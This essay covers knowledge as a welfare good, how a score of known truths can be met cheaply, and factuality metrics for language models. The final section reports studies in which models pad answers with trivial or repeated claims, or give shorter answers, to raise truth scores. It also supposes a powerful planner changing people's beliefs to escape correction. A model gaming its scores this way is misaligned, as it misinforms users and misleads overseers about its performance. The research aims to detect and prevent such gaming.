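# Knowledge as a welfare target: cheap ways of meeting it and proposed repairs

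## Knowledge as part of a good life, and how a target for it can be met cheaply

Many philosophers who study welfare, or well-being, think knowledge is one of the things that make a life go well for the person who lives it. They think it is good for a person to know how the world works and where she stands in it, even if the knowledge earns her nothing and gives her no pleasure. If they are right, anyone with power over other people's lives has a reason to help them know more, and might do so by following a rule that scores how much they know. A school system or an advanced AI system could follow such a rule.

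People can come to know more truths without being much better off. They could memorise a great many tape-measure readings, for example. And someone who wrongly believes that a 37-metre church tower is 40 metres tall becomes right if a builder adds three metres to it. A *knowledge target* is a rule that scores how much knowledge people have, and the *planner* is the human or machine whose job is to maximise that score. We assume that the planner has great power over people's beliefs and surroundings.

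### Why some philosophers put knowledge on the list

*Objective list theory* holds that several things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Derek Parfit named the theory, as Hooker notes in *The Elements of Well-Being*. Its main rivals are hedonism, which counts only pleasure and pain, and the desire theory, which says a person does well when she gets what she wants. Hooker thinks the desire theory counts too many things as good for a person. Someone might want, for its own sake, to count all the blades of grass in the lawns along a street, but getting his wish would not in itself do him any good.

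W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century British moral philosopher, named four things that are good in themselves: virtue, knowledge, justice and pleasure. He ranked knowledge below virtue and above pleasure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010). He also ranked it above "right opinion", a true belief that falls short of a grasp of the facts. He thought opinion lacks the certainty of knowledge and always rests partly on wishes, hopes, fears or stray associations of ideas. By this very high standard, a careful forecaster who works from the best polling data has only an opinion, even if wishful thinking played no part in it.

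Thomas Hurka (2023) starts from Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user the inner feelings of any activity she picks. She can seem to herself to be climbing Everest while she lies in a tank. Hurka argues that such a life falls short largely because the user has false beliefs about her place in the world and achieves none of the things she thinks she is achieving. She lacks knowledge and achievement, which are both forms of contact with reality.

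Hooker argues more directly, by comparing two possible lives for the same person that are as alike as they can be, except that one contains considerably more important knowledge. He judges that the life with less is worse for the person who lives it. A hedonist will answer that the extra knowledge must have brought extra pleasure, which explains the difference. Hooker replies that it need not have. Important knowledge sometimes makes people less happy or spoils friendships, so the two lives could match in every other good. This reply works against the claim that knowledge always comes with other goods, but it is weaker against the suspicion that readers comparing the two lives can't help imagining the goods that usually accompany knowledge.

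Hooker's list of goods includes "important knowledge", and Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, likewise includes "meaningful knowledge". These adjectives matter for anyone writing a target, because an argument about two lives that differ in important knowledge does not support the claim that every further truth benefits the person who knows it.

Richard Kraut doubts this whole style of argument. Hurka often asks which of two imaginary worlds is better, for instance a world of selfish people or an equally pleasant world with some benevolence in it. In his review of *The Best Things in Life*, Hurka's book for general readers, Kraut grants that the benevolent world may be better, but denies that the benevolent people in it must therefore be better off. Perhaps they merely feel as they ought to. Similarly, a world whose inhabitants understand it might be a better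 world even if the understanding doesn't benefit each of them. Hooker's version doesn't rely on this inference, since he asks from the start which life is better *for the person*, but it does depend on our being able to tell a life that is good for its owner from a life we admire. If Kraut's doubt is right about knowledge, a planner might still have a reason to spread it, but could no longer claim to do so for people's own good. This would matter whenever people would rather not know.

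### What it takes to know something

For Hurka, to know that there is a sheep in the field you must believe it, and it must be true. You must also have justification, meaning evidence that makes the belief highly probable (he suggests 0.95), and you must believe because of that evidence. He rejects the view that a belief is justified if it comes from any process that usually produces true beliefs. Thermometers are reliable too, and he doesn't think the world is much better for containing them, whereas believing on evidence is an exercise of reason. So a planner that wrote true beliefs straight into people's heads, without any evidence, would not give them knowledge on his account.

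In the *Meno*, Plato asks why we should want more than true belief, since a traveller with a true belief about the road to Larissa will get there just as well as one who knows the way. He answers that knowledge is tied down, so the traveller who knows is less likely to turn back when the road seems to bend in the wrong direction.

The philosopher Edmund Gettier showed with examples that a belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. In one such example, you have strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and you infer that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones doesn't own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona, which you had no way of knowing. Your belief is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge, because your evidence was about Jones and the belief is true only because of where Brown is.

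So knowledge needs some connection between the truth and either the belief or its justification, and philosophers disagree about which connection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* lists several proposals. Some require that the belief is not true by accident, or that the fact caused the belief in an appropriate way. Others require that the person would not have held the belief if it had been false, or that the belief would have been true in every similar situation in which she held it. Hurka proposes that the fact that makes the belief true must help explain why the person is justified in holding it. For now, we can treat knowledge as justified true belief plus some such connection.

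### From valuing knowledge to scoring it

A person can value knowledge without trying to produce as much of it as possible. Ross valued it, but he thought promoting the good was only one of five basic duties, alongside keeping promises, repaying favours, making up for wrongs and not harming others, and that the other four were generally weightier. A planner who followed Ross would not break a promise or injure anyone to make a town slightly better informed. Hurka, in *Value Theory*, describes views on which we should respect goods such as knowledge as well as bring them about, so that we have a separate and stronger duty not to destroy them. Knowledge is also one good among several, and Hurka (2019) asks whether impressive enough knowledge could make up for a life without any pleasure. Someone who values both can hesitate over that question, but a planner whose only instruction is to raise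 a knowledge score has no reason to.

The simplest such instruction is the *counting rule*, one point for each truth a person knows:

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{p} K(i,p)$$

Here $n$ is the number of people, $p$ runs over truths, and $K(i,p)$ is 1 if person $i$ knows $p$ and 0 if she doesn't. Two neighbours who both know that the well is dry add two points. False beliefs don't lower the score. Defining $K$ requires deciding what counts as knowing, which is where the philosophy of the last few paragraphs comes in. The formula omits Hooker's word "important".

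A similar problem has already come up in ethics. Hurka considers a version of the desire theory on which the good consists in having a desire and having it satisfied, with intense desires counting for more. People should then cultivate intense desires that are certain to be satisfied, such as the desire that grass be green or that two plus two equal four. Hardly any desire theorists hold this version. Most say that what a person wants is good, and that her wanting it is only the condition that makes it good. On their view, creating new desires does not in itself benefit her.

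The gap between score and value may do little harm while the planner is weak. A school board with a knowledge target can hire a science teacher, keep the library open later or buy better maps. It will pick whichever adds the most known truths, and that will probably be a decent choice, because everything the board can do is some form of teaching.

Let $A$ be the set of actions available to a planner, $S(a)$ the score of action $a$, and $V(a)$ the good that comes of it. The planner chooses the action in $A$ with the highest score. Adding actions to $A$ can't lower the score of the chosen action, since every old option is still available, but it can lower the value. If a new action has the highest score and hardly any value, the planner takes it, however much good the action with the next-highest score would have done.

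Years of good results under a weak planner are therefore poor evidence that the target is sound, because the planner may only have lacked the means to do worse. A strong planner is also harder to correct. Parents can vote out a school board that replaces lessons with tape measures, but a planner with power over people's beliefs can change what parents think of the tape measures. Power is not bad in itself, since a more capable planner would teach better if $S$ and $V$ always ranked the options the same way.

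### Five policies for one town

We can compare targets by applying them to the same imaginary town of 100 people, where a planner can carry out any one of the five policies below. All the figures are invented.

| Policy | What the planner does | Invented figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teaching | Teaches people science, history and the facts of daily life | 1,000 truths learned per person |
| Trivia | Has people measure things and remember the readings | 1,000,000 readings learned per person |
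| Self-reference | Has people attend to their own beliefs | 1,000,000 truths about his or her own beliefs learned per person |
| Belief-fixing | Alters the world until false beliefs come true | 1,000 beliefs made true per person |
| Simplified world | Replaces the surroundings with something simple, which people then come to know thoroughly | None |

Under Trivia, people actually take the measurements, so they have excellent evidence for what they believe. At one reading every ten seconds, eight hours a day, a million readings take about 347 days, and the planner gives people whatever memory aids they need. Under Self-reference, a man who believes that bread is expensive notices that he believes it, then notices that he has noticed, and so on. Each time, he forms a new belief that he can notice in turn.

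Under Belief-fixing, the false beliefs are reasonable. An old survey misprints the height of the church tower as 40 metres when it is 37, and everyone has read the survey. The planner adds three metres of stone and tells nobody. It stocks the river with the trout that people wrongly thought were there, and makes the other false beliefs on the list true in the same way.

The Simplified world can be pictured as a flat white plain with a few coloured blocks that move according to one rule. It has no figure because its striking feature is the large share of the facts that people know, and the number of facts depends on how one counts them. Simplifying the world this way would also destroy much besides knowledge, including most of what people there had hoped to achieve. An objective list theorist could condemn it on those grounds alone, but the test for a knowledge target is how the plain scores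 on that target alone.

### What makes a route cheap

A way of raising the score is *cheap* if it doesn't also increase whatever made knowledge seem worth having, however much money or labour it takes. Hurka points out that it could be immensely difficult to find out how many blades of grass a lawn had a hundred years ago, and the answer would still be trivial. Belief-fixing, which needs stonemasons, might well take more labour than Teaching and still be cheap in this sense.

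The definition leaves open why knowledge seemed worth having, and the philosophers above disagree about that. Hurka values contact with reality through the use of reason, and gives more weight to truths that explain many others. Hooker broadly agrees about explanation but ranks self-knowledge higher still. He thinks it matters more to know your own failings than to know general truths of physics. So a truth about one's own mind isn't trivial just because of its subject. Someone who realises that she has been a coward has learned something, but it is hard to say the same of someone who registers one more belief about his own beliefs after hundreds like it.

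Kraut would place part of the value outside known truths. No biologist now accepts the framework on which Aristotle's biology rested, and Kraut denies that Aristotle had knowledge of the living things he studied. But Kraut thinks the depth of curiosity Aristotle developed is good for anyone to have. The counting rule gives no points for curiosity, so the score can also stay the same while a person gains something valuable.

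Whether a policy is cheap is therefore open to argument, most of all for Trivia. Kraut observes that Hurka, writing about a man who counts the grass on his lawn, never quite decides whether the knowledge has a little value or none. If a tape-measure reading is worth nothing in itself, a million of them are worth nothing, and the policy is as cheap as it looks. But if each reading is worth even a little, and the values add up, then enough readings are worth more than an education, and anyone who finds that absurd has to explain which step is wrong.

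## Counting known truths, and how trivial and self-referential truths inflate the count

Epistemologists encountered the problem of worthless truths while debating the aim of inquiry. On a traditional view, inquiry aims at truth, and true belief is the only thing worth having for its own sake from a purely intellectual point of view. Critics replied that we happily ignore most of the truths we could learn, and seem right to do so.

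### Telephone directories and grains of sand

Treanor (2012), in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, collects several versions of this reply, which he thinks is mistaken. William Alston remarked that if we only wanted to accumulate truths, we could do no better than memorise telephone directories. Dennis Whitcomb thinks it is better to know deep truths of physics than the number of grains of sand on the nearest beach, and that someone who knew a great many truths about sand would still be poorly off. Susan Haack noted that truths are much easier to get if trivial ones are acceptable, as they are to a planner who follows the counting rule.

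Michael DePaul gave the most careful version. Take a well-established scientific theory together with all the evidence for it, which adds up to a large number of beliefs. Now take an equal number of justified true beliefs about simple sums and about whatever happens to be passing through your mind. DePaul expects most people to say that the first set is better. Hu (2016), in *Why Do True Beliefs Differ in Epistemic Value?*, lays out the argument in steps:

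1. If only true beliefs have basic intellectual value, then any two sets with the same number of true beliefs are equally valuable.
2. Some sets with the same number of true beliefs differ in value.
3. So it is false that only true beliefs have basic intellectual value.

Hu rejects the first step because true beliefs could be the only valuable ones without being equally valuable, just as only human beings can philosophise but may not all be equally good at it. The counting rule can't be defended this way, because it gives every known truth one point by definition. DePaul's two sets get the same score, so anyone who prefers the theory to the sums and stray thoughts has to reject the rule as a measure of how well people are doing.

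Jonathan Kvanvig and Michael Lynch might resist the preference. As Grimm (2008) explains in *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values*, both hold that every truth, however trivial, gives us some reason to know it, though other interests usually override that reason. Grimm finds this hard to believe. Suppose there are 53 motes of dust on his desk. If counting them were worth doing for its own sake, an immortal with time to spare would have a good reason to count them, and Grimm thinks immortality would then be a dreary prospect. He thinks the best evidence that such truths have no value in themselves is that they don't appeal to us at all. This is some evidence, but it isn't conclusive, since many people find trigonometry just as unappealing.

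Even if Kvanvig and Lynch are right, their view is little reassurance to someone writing a target. They rely on our other interests, and on our limited time and memory, to keep us from spending our lives on trivial truths. A planner instructed only to raise the count of known truths has no other interests, and a powerful one can give people more time and better memories.

### Padding the count

The most obvious way to inflate the count is to collect trivia. Ernest Sosa imagines a cubic foot of the Sahara, in which the grains in every pair lie at a particular distance and direction from each other. A million grains would make almost 500 billion pairs, and each of these truths is as easy to believe as the last. At the pace set for Trivia, someone could collect about 63 million readings in sixty years. Her memory would fail long before she had collected them all, and if she relied on enough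 memory aids, it would be doubtful whether she knew the readings or only had them written down.

You can infer more truths without measuring anything. If you know $p$, you can infer "$p$ or $q$" for any $q$, true or false. You can also infer "not not $p$", then add two more "nots", and so on forever. Grimm mentions joining one's beliefs with "and". Since $n$ separate truths have $2^n - n - 1$ combinations of two or more, twenty facts about the town have 1,048,555, which is more than the million readings under Trivia.

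As Hu points out, how many truths a person believes is a matter of psychology, and people often believe something without believing everything it entails. So the planner has to get them to draw the inferences. It is easy to infer "The well is dry or the moon is made of cheese" from "The well is dry." A sentence with two "nots" is also easy, but four take a moment, and with forty a reader has to count them. Since forty is even, she can work out that the sentence is true, but she has then learned something about a string of words without thinking the thought they express. Long conjunctions raise a similar problem. She may well believe all twenty facts, but it is doubtful that she has a million further beliefs, one for each way of combining them.

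The writer of a target might try to avoid the psychology by giving people credit for everything that follows from what they know. Then a single known truth is worth infinitely many points. Everyone who knows anything has an infinite score, and Teaching does no better than leaving the town alone. (A language model can print derived truths without anyone believing them, but the counting rule gives points only for what people know.)

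Self-reference works differently, because believing itself produces the new truths. The man who believes that bread is expensive can come to believe that he believes it, but after three or four rounds it is hard to say what more he would be believing. If he has 1,000 beliefs and can manage three rounds on each, he gains only 3,000 truths, and the planner needs a million.

It can get them by having people keep a record. The man writes down a belief, then notes that this is the first entry on his list. That note becomes the second entry, and he can note that too. "This is entry number 800,000" is about as easy to understand as "this is entry number 8", so this series doesn't run out the way the nested one does. Only time and memory limit it, as with tape-measure readings. Because the entries describe the list itself, he needs no sand or telephone book, and almost nothing else from the outside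 world, to keep adding to it. The beliefs about one's passing thoughts in DePaul's second set are similar, but nothing in his example requires one belief to give rise to the next.

### Whether known truths can be counted

The discussion so far has assumed that each person knows some number of truths. Treanor (2013), in *The Measure of Knowledge*, doubts this. He asks what makes it true that you know more now than you did when you were ten. The natural answer is that you now have more justified true beliefs. But it is easy to treat "more truth" as if it meant "more truths". Treanor's *Atoms and Knowledge* gives an example from Foley and Fumerton, who equate finding out as much as we can about the world with believing as many truths as possible. Anyone who writes a counting rule makes the same assumption.

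Treanor starts from the claim, which most philosophers accept, that there are infinitely many truths. A ten-year-old is ignorant of infinitely many of them, and so is the adult she becomes, because taking a finite number away from an infinite collection leaves a collection of the same size. But the adult is less ignorant, so the number of truths a person doesn't know can't be the measure of her ignorance. To extend the point to knowledge, Treanor imagines that each of us has a counterpart who knows exactly the truths we don't. The ten-year-old's counterpart knows more than the adult's, although both know the same number of truths.

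This argument doesn't defeat the counting rule for ordinary people. If everyone in the town has a finite number of beliefs, the score $S$ is finite and can go up and down. But the argument rules out some similar targets. A planner told to minimise the number of truths people don't know can never make progress. Treanor argues in *The Proper Work of the Intellect* that it makes no sense to speak of a ratio here, so the fraction of truths that people know isn't a usable target either. The Simplified world seems to do well because its people know such a large share of the facts, but that share may not exist if there are infinitely many facts even about a white plain with some blocks on it.

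A further difficulty is that beliefs don't seem to come in units. Michael Williams believes that his dog is in the garden. Does he also believe that it is not in the house, not in the basement and not in Siberia, or are these part of the original belief? He compares counting his beliefs to counting the drops of water in a bucket. Treanor thinks the problem goes beyond our not knowing how to count. To believe there is milk in the refrigerator, you have to believe a good deal about milk, refrigerators and what it is for one thing to be inside another. If believing all this is part of believing there is milk in the refrigerator, then "one belief" is just the portion of something continuous that a sentence picks out.

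David Lewis compared belief to a map. You can't tear from a street map a snippet that shows only that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy, because it will also show that the two districts touch. Robert Stalnaker objected that this is a fact about maps, and that a single map can still represent many separate things, which we could count. Treanor replies that what a map or a sentence represents is just as hard to divide up. His earlier *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry* gives the example of the truth that one grain of sand is so many millimetres from another. This could be one truth, or three if we separate out the claims that each thing is a grain of sand, or five if we add that each exists.

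Hu answers that we can set all this aside, since what matters is how many truths a person actually believes, and two people could easily believe the same number. But that assumes that beliefs come in units, which Treanor questions. Hu's better answer needs no exact count. He compares the truths about how many commas there are on each page of every book published since 1990 with the single truth that oxygen is necessary for combustion. However much the truth about oxygen contains, there are surely more truths about commas, yet Hu finds the truth about oxygen more valuable. If he is right, even a rough count is enough to show that a larger number of truths isn't always more valuable.

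The missing unit also causes a practical problem, because the writer of a target has to choose something to count and will probably choose sentences. Treanor compares this to measuring the whisky in a bottle by passing it round the room and counting the swigs, which doesn't work because swigs vary in size. Rewarding people or systems for the number of sentences also encourages them to make each sentence say less. A planner that earns a point per sentence will break "the old stone tower stands north of the river" into separate sentences saying that there is a tower, that it is old, that it is made of stone, that there is a river, and so on. Its score will rise although people have learned the same thing.

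The problem about units does not rule out all self-referential truths. If nobody has a definite number of beliefs, then nobody can know a truth of the form "this is my $n$th belief". But a written list has a definite number of entries, and whoever keeps the list can know that number.

### Smith and Jones

Treanor argues that even if we could solve the problem of units, so that everything people know broke down into a finite number of basic truths, the count could still be the wrong measure. He notes that we can count sins, but how much a person has sinned is surely what matters on Judgement Day. Truths may differ in size too. The truth that the universe expanded enormously just after the Big Bang seems bigger than the truth that his shirt has an even number of threads.

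Treanor's main example is a pair of men with equally extraordinary minds. Smith travels the world and eventually comes to know everything in the thirty volumes of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, all of which we assume to be true. Jones spends his life in a small windowless room with only a crude tape measure, repeatedly pulling it out and remembering what it reads. Smith discovers the strong nuclear force, for example, while Jones discovers that on pull number 18,756,391 the tape reads between 55 and 56 inches. Treanor stipulates that Jones works fast enough to learn at least one basic truth for every one Smith learns, so Jones's count is at least as high. But Treanor thinks Smith clearly knows more. If so, knowing more is not a matter of knowing a greater number of truths.

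Treanor's second example makes it harder to reply that Jones knows just as much as Smith, and that we are confusing how much he knows with how interesting or useful it is. Smith knows what the encyclopaedia says about apples. Jones has a name that in fact refers to apples, and he knows a vast number of truths to the effect that the thing it names is not this or that point on a certain line. He can know any number of truths about apples in this way and still have no idea what an apple is, so it would be odd to insist that he knows as much about apples as Smith does.

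Jones may know less than Smith, or he may know as much but have knowledge that is less worth having. Someone writing a target doesn't need to decide which, because either way the counting rule gives Jones at least as many points as Smith, so the score has to include something else. Treanor would replace the count with a measure of how closely the world as a person represents it resembles the actual world.

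The people under Trivia are better off than Jones in one respect because they keep whatever they knew before, but they lose about a year of their lives.

### Sorting truths into kinds

Hurka wants to keep counting known truths. In a 2024 lecture at Oxford, he assumes that the value of your knowledge depends on how many items you know and how significant each one is. He thinks that gaining a new item without losing any old ones improves your state of mind. He recalls facing the obvious objection at a Harvard job interview, with Robert Nozick among the interviewers. He was asked whether it is good in itself to know how many grains of sand are on the beach at Coney Island, and he says he could have given a better answer.

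His answer now is that such knowledge has a tiny amount of value. He rejects a threshold below which truths are worth nothing, because any number of truths just below it would then be worth less together than a single truth just above it, which he finds unintuitive. He adds that collecting trivial truths will almost always be a mistake, because you could have been doing something better. That is good advice for a person with an ordinary amount of time, but it doesn't address the case where a million trivial truths add up to more value than the better activity.

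Hurka's repair for the endless truths that follow from $p$ does deal with them, if we extend it. He suggests dividing truths into a large but finite set of kinds. Once you know one truth of a kind, further truths of the same kind add nothing, or add amounts that fall rapidly towards zero. What matters most is then how many kinds of truth you know something about. Suppose that the first truth in kind $k$ is worth $w_k$, that each further truth in that kind is worth a fraction $r$ of the one before, and that a person knows $n_k$ truths of that kind. Her total is

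$$\sum_k w_k\,\frac{1-r^{\,n_k}}{1-r}$$

No kind can contribute more than $w_k/(1-r)$. Suppose a tape-measure reading has a weight of 0.01 and $r$ is one half. If all the readings are of one kind, the first is worth 0.01, the second 0.005 and the third 0.0025, and a million of them can't be worth more than 0.02. The first ten already provide 99.9 per cent of that. If each reading is its own kind, none is discounted and a million are worth 10,000, so sorting the same readings differently changes their total value by a factor of 500,000.

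The count therefore depends on how truths are sorted into kinds, and Hurka concedes that nature doesn't supply the kinds. He regards the sorting as an evaluative exercise, which reflects the thought that it is better to know a greater variety of truths, or perhaps that if the same facts make two propositions true, knowing both is not much better than knowing one. The second suggestion is more precise, and it works well against padding the count with logical variants. The fact that the well is dry makes it true that the well is dry, that the well is not not dry, and that the well is dry or the moon is made of cheese. But the suggestion doesn't prevent padding by repeated tape measurements, because each measurement is a new event, so a new fact makes each reading true. The same goes for each new entry on the self-describing list.

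To stop these we have to sort by topic, as Hurka does later in the lecture for a different purpose. The scores per person below for the first three policies assume a weight of 1 for a taught truth and 0.01 for a reading or a truth about one's own beliefs. They also assume that $r$ is one half and that Teaching covers 100 topics with ten truths in each.

| Policy | Counting rule | Sorted by topic | Every truth its own kind |
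| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teaching | 1,000 | 199.8 | 1,000 |
| Trivia | 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 10,000 |
| Self-reference | 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 10,000 |

Sorting by topic gives the ranking most people would want, but the planner could overturn it by choosing what people measure. It can have them measure doors, then measure spoons, then weigh the spoons. If the sorting treats these as different topics, and the planner finds 10,000 such topics with 100 readings in each, Trivia is worth 200 points and narrowly beats Teaching. Someone other than the planner should therefore decide whether the lengths and weights of spoons are one topic or two.

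The fast discount also penalizes good teaching. With $r$ at one half, the eleventh truth that someone learns about chemistry is worth less than a thousandth of the first, so a planner would give everyone a handful of facts about each subject and train no chemists. Under a gentler discount, with each truth worth 99 per cent of the one before, Teaching scores about 956, and a single topic of readings can never be worth more than 1 point. But a thousand topics of readings are then enough to overtake Teaching, where before it took 10,000. A gentler discount penalizes in-depth study less, but it also reduces the number of topics the planner has to invent.

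Sorting also undervalues some self-knowledge. Suppose that all truths about one's own mind are of one kind, and a woman has noted twenty of her beliefs before she realises that she has been a coward. Her realisation is the twenty-first truth, so it counts for about a millionth of its full weight. Counting the weightiest truths in each kind first would fix this, but it requires weights that distinguish a truth about cowardice from one about the price of bread, and sorting doesn't provide them.

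### Taking points off for error

The counting rule subtracts nothing for false beliefs, so a planner has no reason to avoid spreading them. Adding a penalty seems sensible. The philosopher William James held that people who seek knowledge have two separate duties, to know the truth and to avoid error, and that which one we put first can affect our whole intellectual lives. With a penalty of $\lambda$ points for each false belief, the target becomes the number of truths people know minus $\lambda$ times the number of falsehoods they believe.

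Someone then has to choose $\lambda$. Wayne Riggs illustrates the difficulty with a story, which Treanor quotes at length, about two inspectors at different widget plants. In a year, Mr Nervous lets out only one working widget and no defective ones, while Ms Careless lets out 90,000 working widgets and 10,000 defective ones. Which of them did better depends on how much the company minds a defective widget compared with how much it wants a working one. If each working widget earns one point, Mr Nervous comes out ahead once each defective one loses about nine, and Riggs's story gives no basis for deciding whether nine is too many.

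A penalty for errors doesn't discourage padding, because people rarely get trivial truths wrong. Suppose people misread the tape once in a thousand pulls, and Teaching leaves each person with fifty misunderstandings on top of the 1,000 truths. With a penalty of nine points per error, Trivia falls from 1,000,000 to 990,000 and Teaching falls from 1,000 to 550. Trivia scores 1,000 times as much as Teaching without the penalty and 1,800 times as much with it. Self-reference may lose even less, since people are seldom wrong about whether they have just added an entry to a list.

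The planner can also escape the penalty by removing beliefs. Consider someone who believes that her neighbour is honest, on evidence that makes it 80 per cent likely. Hurka suggested that knowledge requires evidence that makes a belief about 95 per cent likely, so her belief earns no points even if it is true. If it is false, it loses $\lambda$ points. The average loss is $0.2\lambda$, so the planner does better to remove the belief however small the penalty is. With a penalty above 19 points, the planner would also start to remove beliefs that only just qualify as knowledge. Most of what people think about politics, next week's weather and one another rests on evidence weaker than 95 per cent. The planner could replace her belief with a hedged one, so that she knows there is an 80 per cent chance that her neighbour is honest, and score a point for that, but she would no longer believe that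 her neighbour is honest.

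## What language models do when they are scored on the truth of their statements

The town planner that follows the counting rule is hypothetical, but researchers have tried something similar with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. These models often state falsehoods fluently. To measure the problem, researchers score how much of what a model writes is true, and some have trained models to raise the score. Some of the trained models padded their answers with safe truths, and some said less.

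### A score for true claims

Much of this work builds on a score that Min, Krishna and colleagues proposed in *FActScore* (2023). They split a text into "atomic facts", short statements that each carry one piece of information, and look each one up in a trusted source such as Wikipedia. If a text $y$ contains $T$ atomic facts and the source supports $F$ of them, its score is

$$f(y) = \frac{F}{T}$$

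A model's score is the average over the questions it answers. Human checkers reviewed biographies that several models wrote of 183 people. ChatGPT scored 58 per cent, and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, scored 71.5 per cent.

FActScore gives every atomic fact the same weight, as the counting rule does, and has the same problem of deciding where one truth ends and the next begins. Another language model usually splits the text into facts. Unlike the counting rule, FActScore measures the share of a text's facts that are right, so it ignores what the text leaves out. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. Questions that a model declines to answer don't count toward its average. Min and colleagues also found that facts near the end of a text were less often right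 than facts near the beginning, so a model could improve its score by stopping early.

The human checkers could mark a fact as irrelevant to the question, and the published figures imply that such facts counted against the model. But checking by hand cost about four dollars a text, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, which checks only whether each fact is true.

### Padding on purpose

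Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CORE*, describe two easy ways for a model to raise this score. It can state what is true of almost anyone, such as that the person exists and has a reputation, or it can repeat one safe fact in different words. In their example, an ordinary biography of the footballer Adil Rami scores 81.5 per cent, and a text that keeps restating that he plays football scores 100 per cent.

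Padding raises a text's score by diluting its errors. A text with 15 true claims and 15 false ones scores 50 per cent. Adding 30 safe truths raises the score to 75 per cent, because 45 of the 60 claims are now true, but the 15 false claims remain.

To see how far this could go, Jiang and colleagues wrote a few padded biographies by hand and had Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, produce many more in the same style. They then fine-tuned (trained further) Mistral and the much older GPT-2 on these biographies. The fine-tuned models padded their answers to an ordinary request for a biography. The scores below are percentages, first under FActScore alone and then with Core, the filter they propose.

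| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, by Mistral | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Trivial claims, by Mistral | 83.0 | 36.2 |
| Repeated claims, by Mistral | 78.0 | 21.9 |
| Trivial claims, by GPT-2 | 82.2 | 0.7 |
| Repeated claims, by GPT-2 | 35.4 | 5.4 |

GPT-2 is a far weaker model than Mistral, but its trivial biographies scored 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary ones. Repetition worked poorly for GPT-2, perhaps because a model has to know a fact about a person before it can repeat it, as Jiang and colleagues suggest.

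In a second test, they took Mistral's ordinary biographies and made some of the true claims false, which lowered the score from 54.0 to 47.7 per cent. Adding six trivial sentences to each biography brought the score back up to 54.2, and adding ten raised it to 57.0. The altered biographies would still leave readers worse informed than the originals.

These models padded because they had learned from padded examples. They show that padding raises the score, but not that a model trained to raise the score would start padding without such examples. Some scores are harder to raise this way. On VeriScore, which extracts only claims that someone could sensibly check, trivial descriptions of places scored 67.4 per cent and ordinary ones 78.7. Repeated claims scored 78.9, about the same as ordinary text.

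### How Core picks the claims that count

Core runs after a text is split into claims and before the claims are checked. When one claim follows from another, Core counts at most one of them. For example, a text can't get credit for saying both that Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot on Apollo 11 and that he was a pilot, because the first claim implies the second.

To decide which claims to keep, Core measures how surprising each one is. Jiang and colleagues draw up a short list $H$ of statements that are supposed to hold for nearly any subject of the kind in question. For biographies these include "X is a person", "X breathes" and "X exists". Another model then estimates the probability $p(c \mid h)$ that a claim $c$ is true, given a statement $h$ from the list. The weight of the claim is

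$$w(c) = \min_{h \in H}\bigl(-\log p(c \mid h)\bigr)$$

Less likely claims have larger weights. If the model estimates a 90 per cent chance that a person has achieved something, that claim has a weight of about 0.1. If it estimates a one in a thousand chance that a person flew on Apollo 11, the weight is about 6.9. Taking the minimum means that a claim has a low weight if any one statement on the list makes it likely.

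Core then picks the set of claims with the greatest total weight:

$$\max_{x}\ \sum_i w_i x_i \quad \text{where } x_i \in \{0,1\} \text{ and } x_i + x_j \le 1 \text{ if either claim follows from the other}$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if Core keeps claim $i$. A further condition limits how many of the kept claims the splitter can have gotten wrong, and Core drops any claim that follows from the list. FActScore or a similar score checks the remaining claims.

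The weights make it harder to raise a score by listing every possibility. If a text claims that a coin lands heads and also that it lands tails, one of the claims is true, so the text would score 50 per cent if the two were scored separately. Core instead keeps the combined claim, which is false, because its probability is lower than the product of the separate claims' probabilities. The same rule is less effective against splitting up a true sentence. For example, "the tower is old" and "the tower is made of stone" tend to be true together, because old towers are often made of stone. Their separate weights therefore add up to more than the weight of the combined claim, and Core keeps the separate claims.

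Padded texts scored lower than ordinary ones with Core in every comparison that Jiang and colleagues ran, though the gap was only five points with one way of splitting the text. Adding ten trivial sentences to the falsified biographies raised their score only from 41.0 to 42.2 per cent, well below the originals' 49.6. Core also lowered the score of honest text, with ordinary answers to medical questions falling from 83.4 to 71.3 per cent.

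There is less evidence about text that nobody padded on purpose. One annotator rated 40 such texts for repetition and triviality. Texts from which Core removed many claims averaged 2.85 for repetition and 1.70 for triviality, compared with 2.80 and 1.50 for texts from which it removed few. Jiang and colleagues take this as support, but differences this small from a single rater could easily be chance. The splitter can also add padding. It turned an ordinary description of North Sentinel Island into a list of 80 entries, which included the fragment "Despite the risks" and repeated the claim that the islanders are a people, listing it four times in all.

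### Models rewarded for true claims

Reinforcement learning is closer to a planner with a target. A model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent, without anyone showing the model examples of padding.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 by scoring the truth of its statements. They report that a model rewarded only for its share of true claims can learn to give much shorter and less detailed answers, because stating one correct fact is far easier than stating fifty. Rewarding detail as well encourages irrelevant answers. In an early experiment, they asked who Leon Wildes was. The model answered that he was an immigration attorney about whom it had few details, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

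The reward they settled on has three parts:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu B$$

$F$ is again the number of true claims, and $T$ is the number of all claims. $B$ is 1 if a language model acting as judge rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The first part rewards accuracy, the second detail, and the third relevance and general quality. The table shows the results of different combinations of these parts, averaged over six sets of questions. GPT-4o is the judge in the last column.

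| Reward | Share of claims that are true | True claims per answer | How often the judge preferred it to the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
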